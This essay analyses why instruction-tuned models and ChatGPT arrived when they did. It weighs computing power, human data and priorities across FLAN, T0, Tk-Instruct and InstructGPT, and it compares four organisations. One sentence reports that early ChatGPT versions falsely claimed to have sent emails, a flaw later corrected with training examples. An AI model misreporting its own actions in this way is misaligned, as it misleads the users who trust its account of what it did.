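The best evidence that computing power was the limit comes from an experiment by Wei and colleagues. They tuned base models of five sizes on the same instruction data and tested them on held-out tasks. Tuning substantially improved the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but made those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion worse. The team suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model would have enough left to apply what it had learned about instructions to new tasks.

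Several other results contradict this as a general rule. If it held, instruction tuning would have had to wait until base models reached between 8 and 68 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, tuned on Natural Instructions | 140 million | With and without instructions, on held-out tasks | Better with instructions |
| FLAN | 422 million to 8 billion | Before and after tuning, on held-out tasks | Worse after tuning |
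| FLAN | 68 billion and 137 billion | Before and after tuning, on held-out tasks | Much better after tuning |
| T0 | 3 billion and 11 billion | Before and after tuning, on held-out tasks | Better after tuning |
| InstructGPT | 1.3 billion | Against the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on customers' prompts | Labelers preferred InstructGPT |

The conflict between FLAN and T0 is the hardest to explain, because both teams used templates and tested on held-out tasks. T0 matched or beat the full-sized FLAN on four of the six datasets that Webson's team compared, with less than a tenth of the parameters. The team suggested that this might be because T0's templates were more varied and because it started from a version of T5 that had first been trained to fill in missing text, which earlier studies had found to be a very effective form of pretraining.

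T0 was also tuned on about 100 times as many tokens as FLAN. FLAN's 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens come to about 246 million tokens. The T0 team processed 250 billion tokens in 270 hours across all its runs, so a 27-hour run covered about 25 billion. T0 got better at new tasks with this extra training. It should have gotten worse if FLAN's small models had failed because the training tasks used up their capacity. Perhaps those models had too little training, enough to disrupt what they already did but not enough to teach them to generalize. This is only a guess, since the two projects differed in many other ways.

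T5's design is probably not the whole explanation either. GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter base model for the first Dolly, has the same general design as FLAN's base model, and tuning still taught it to follow requests.

OpenAI's result is easier to reconcile with FLAN's because the two tests measured different things. Wei's team compared each small model with its own untuned version on kinds of tasks left out of its tuning. OpenAI compared a small tuned model with a large untuned one, GPT-3, on prompts much like those in the training data. GPT-3 sometimes answered a request with more requests, so the small model could win with a mediocre answer. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT models were still preferred when GPT-3's prompt included text encouraging it to follow instructions, but this finding was for the models in general, not specifically the smallest one.

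There is probably no single minimum model size. A small model can learn to respond to common requests in a suitable form, but it takes a larger model or more varied training to do unfamiliar tasks correctly. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman said that a weak model can learn almost any particular skill with enough data, but a strong one may need little or no data for it. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email when they could not. About 30 examples of the model explaining what it could not do corrected this, even for abilities the examples did not mention.

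Extra computing power can therefore reduce the amount of human data a developer needs. In the Super-NaturalInstructions experiments, a wider range of tasks likewise made up for a smaller model. A team with a weak base model in 2019 would have needed more data than OpenAI did in 2020, so the limits on computing power and human data are hard to separate.

### The computing needed for tuning

Tuning took little computing power. The table compares three tuning runs with the pretraining of T5, all on the third generation of Google's AI chips. A core-hour is one processing core working for one hour.

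| Run | Parameters | Cores | Hours | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, tuning | 137 billion | 128 | 60 | 7,680 |
| T0, tuning | 11 billion | 512 | 27 | 13,824 |
| Tk-Instruct, tuning | 11 billion | 256 | 4 | 1,024 |
| T5, pretraining | 11 billion | 1,024 | 528 | 540,672 |

Tuning T0 took 2.6% as many core-hours as pretraining T5. Tuning FLAN took fewer core-hours than tuning T0, despite FLAN's size, because it used much less text. Tuning Tk-Instruct took about 0.2% as many core-hours as pretraining T5, although it started from a slightly different version of T5 that may have taken more or fewer core-hours to pretrain.

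Smaller models cost even less to tune. Wang and colleagues tuned versions of T5 with 3 billion or fewer parameters in six hours on eight A100 graphics chips. Each run would cost $96 to $192 at an assumed rental price of $2 to $4 per chip-hour.

A project needs many training runs. All the training for T0, including trial runs, took ten times as long as training the final model alone. Webson and colleagues still thought dozens of organizations could replicate their work, and named money as the main barrier. Wang's team, which used Google's research chips as well as AI2's own, said it could not afford to train larger models than it did.

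These limits affected how good an academic model could be, but they don't explain why no academic group released a model like T0 in 2020, since T5 was already available to tune. Computing power is even less likely to explain OpenAI's wait after June 2020, because the company had already trained GPT-3 and tuning needed far less computing power.

According to Andresen, Long Ouyang concluded from the success of the 1.3-billion-parameter model that it could make more sense to spend money on human feedback than on computing. That advice is useful only to a company that already has a base model.

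Before GPT-3, OpenAI's largest published language model was GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. It was slightly larger than the smallest InstructGPT but had trained on far less text than GPT-3. GPT-2 might have learned to handle simple requests in 2019 if it had been trained on suitable demonstrations, but researchers had little reason to try because it did not seem capable enough to make a useful assistant.

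### What OpenAI chose to work on

Schulman told Patel that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him that language models would be revolutionary. He and his team switched to working on them only after GPT-3. Computing power may therefore have mattered partly because a large model convinced people that the work was worth doing, even if they could have started it with a smaller one.

Ouyang's account of InstructGPT is similar. His team had been studying human feedback "as just a research direction" for a while before OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3. Around that time, a colleague suggested making the models easier for customers to use. Ouyang said getting the original models to work reliably enough for a commercial product took surprising effort and was sometimes impossible. The team then saw promising early results from reinforcement learning, which he called "signs of life", and decided to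 work much harder on it.

The project therefore had less than the team's full attention for part of the seven months before January 2021. OpenAI might have finished sooner if it had committed more people in June 2020, but Ouyang did not say when the extra effort began, so it is impossible to tell whether this would have saved weeks or months. By his account, the team did not yet know the method would work and waited for evidence before making a larger commitment, as most research groups would.

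Priorities are a more plausible explanation for the following year. The January 2021 model stayed in beta until January 2022, when OpenAI made InstructGPT the default. During that year the company had the idea, the computing power and a working model. But it was also gathering customers' prompts and labelers' comparisons, so it may have been waiting partly for data. OpenAI described InstructGPT as the first time it had applied its several years of alignment research to a product. Before OpenAI opened its API in 2020, it had no customers for whom such a model would have been useful.

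### The wait for ChatGPT

Schulman said the idea for ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, because people who ask a question usually want to ask another. OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5, the base for the chat model, at the beginning of 2022, and his team worked on the assistant for most of the year. Some of that work went into web browsing, which the team later made less prominent because the model already had so much knowledge. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August. Its first tuned versions excited the company's staff, and Schulman said "people forgot about chat for a little while".

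This is the kind of delay we would expect if OpenAI had other priorities. But priorities can account for at most about ten or eleven months, because GPT-3.5 did not exist before 2022. OpenAI could have built a chatbot on the 2020 version of GPT-3, but it would have been less capable, especially at helping with code.

ChatGPT's makers did not see it as a great technical leap. Liam Fedus, who worked on it, told MIT Technology Review for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (2023) that the company "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". Schulman likewise said that the API already had instruction-following models, and that a recent one with a chat interface would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. That model was good at writing and poetry but worse at facts and at knowing its own limitations. But OpenAI released that model, which it had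 trained with reinforcement learning, in the same week as ChatGPT, so using it would have brought the launch forward by days at most.

Patel also asked whether outsiders could have built ChatGPT by tuning OpenAI's models themselves. Schulman thought they could have come close if GPT-3.5 had been available for tuning, but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. Training a model to match such answers exactly is hard, even when the answers are good. Outsiders would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers, or reinforcement learning. Each round takes time, so starting earlier would not have produced ChatGPT immediately.

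The idea of using a chat format improved the data by changing what labelers were asked to do. OpenAI's earlier models had to complete a text in a helpful way, a task Schulman called poorly defined and confusing to both the model and the labelers. People already had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so labelers agreed more easily on good answers. OpenAI could have asked them to write conversations in 2020 at little extra cost.

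OpenAI assigned far more people to ChatGPT once it had succeeded. The Pragmatic Engineer (2023) reported that the applied engineering team behind ChatGPT had about 130 members. Almost two years earlier, OpenAI had credited 20 people for the InstructGPT paper and its announcement. A public service needs engineers that a research project doesn't, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how OpenAI's priorities changed.

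### Four organizations compared

Comparing organizations might show which resource mattered most. These four released or described instruction-following models between 2021 and April 2022.

| Organization | Largest base model it tuned | Computing power | Prompts from its own users | First model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, 175 billion | Enough to train GPT-3 | Prompts to GPT-3 from June 2020, and to an instruction-following model from January 2021 | January 2021, on its API |
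| Google | LaMDA's base model, 137 billion | Its own AI chips | None used for FLAN | September 2021, in the FLAN paper |
| BigScience, started at Hugging Face | T5, 11 billion | Donated time on Google's chips | None used for T0 | October 2021, free to download |
| AI2 and its partners | mT5, a multilingual version of T5, 13 billion | AI2's graphics chips and Google's research chips | None used for either model | April 2021, a small BART model; April 2022, Tk-Instruct |

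Google's delay is the hardest to explain by a lack of money or computing power. Google made its own chips, had developed T5, and had a base model nearly as large as GPT-3. Yet it published FLAN eight months after OpenAI's customers first had an instruction-following model. A lack of user prompts can't explain when FLAN appeared, because FLAN used none, but it might explain why Google did not build something more like InstructGPT.

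Google's researchers also had different goals. They built FLAN to perform better on language tasks without worked examples, and they tested it on academic datasets. Google also had two conversational models, Meena and LaMDA. Schulman recalled that these were good at chat but their published examples were mostly for fun, such as having the model pretend to be a character. They were not designed to help someone rewrite a piece of code. This fits the priorities explanation, though Schulman worked for a competitor and was describing Google's papers from the outside.

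BigScience had a much smaller budget than Google but published T0 only a month after FLAN. Google's greater wealth therefore seems to have made little difference to when models built from academic datasets appeared. But BigScience did not have to pay for pretraining, because Google had released T5, and Google also donated the computing time for tuning. If Google had kept T5 private, a lack of computing power might have delayed T0 considerably.

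The dates are also imperfect evidence. OpenAI's date marks when customers could use a model, while a paper appears after the work is done, sometimes many months later, so Google may have had a working version of FLAN well before September 2021. The projects were not independent either, since both T0 and Tk-Instruct relied on T5.

Of the four organizations, only OpenAI offered customers an instruction-following model in early 2021. It also differed from the others in having GPT-3, paying customers, experienced labelers, and researchers who had already trained language models on human preferences. Any of these advantages could have been decisive. Even if each had a fixed effect in months, estimating those effects would require at least five organizations with different combinations of the advantages, and more to check the result.

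OpenAI's own history avoids some of these problems, because several of the same people worked on human feedback before and after 2020. They tuned GPT-2 for single tasks in 2019 and had a general instruction-following model by January 2021. OpenAI gained both a much better base model and its first API customers in mid-2020, so it's impossible to tell from the dates which prompted the change.
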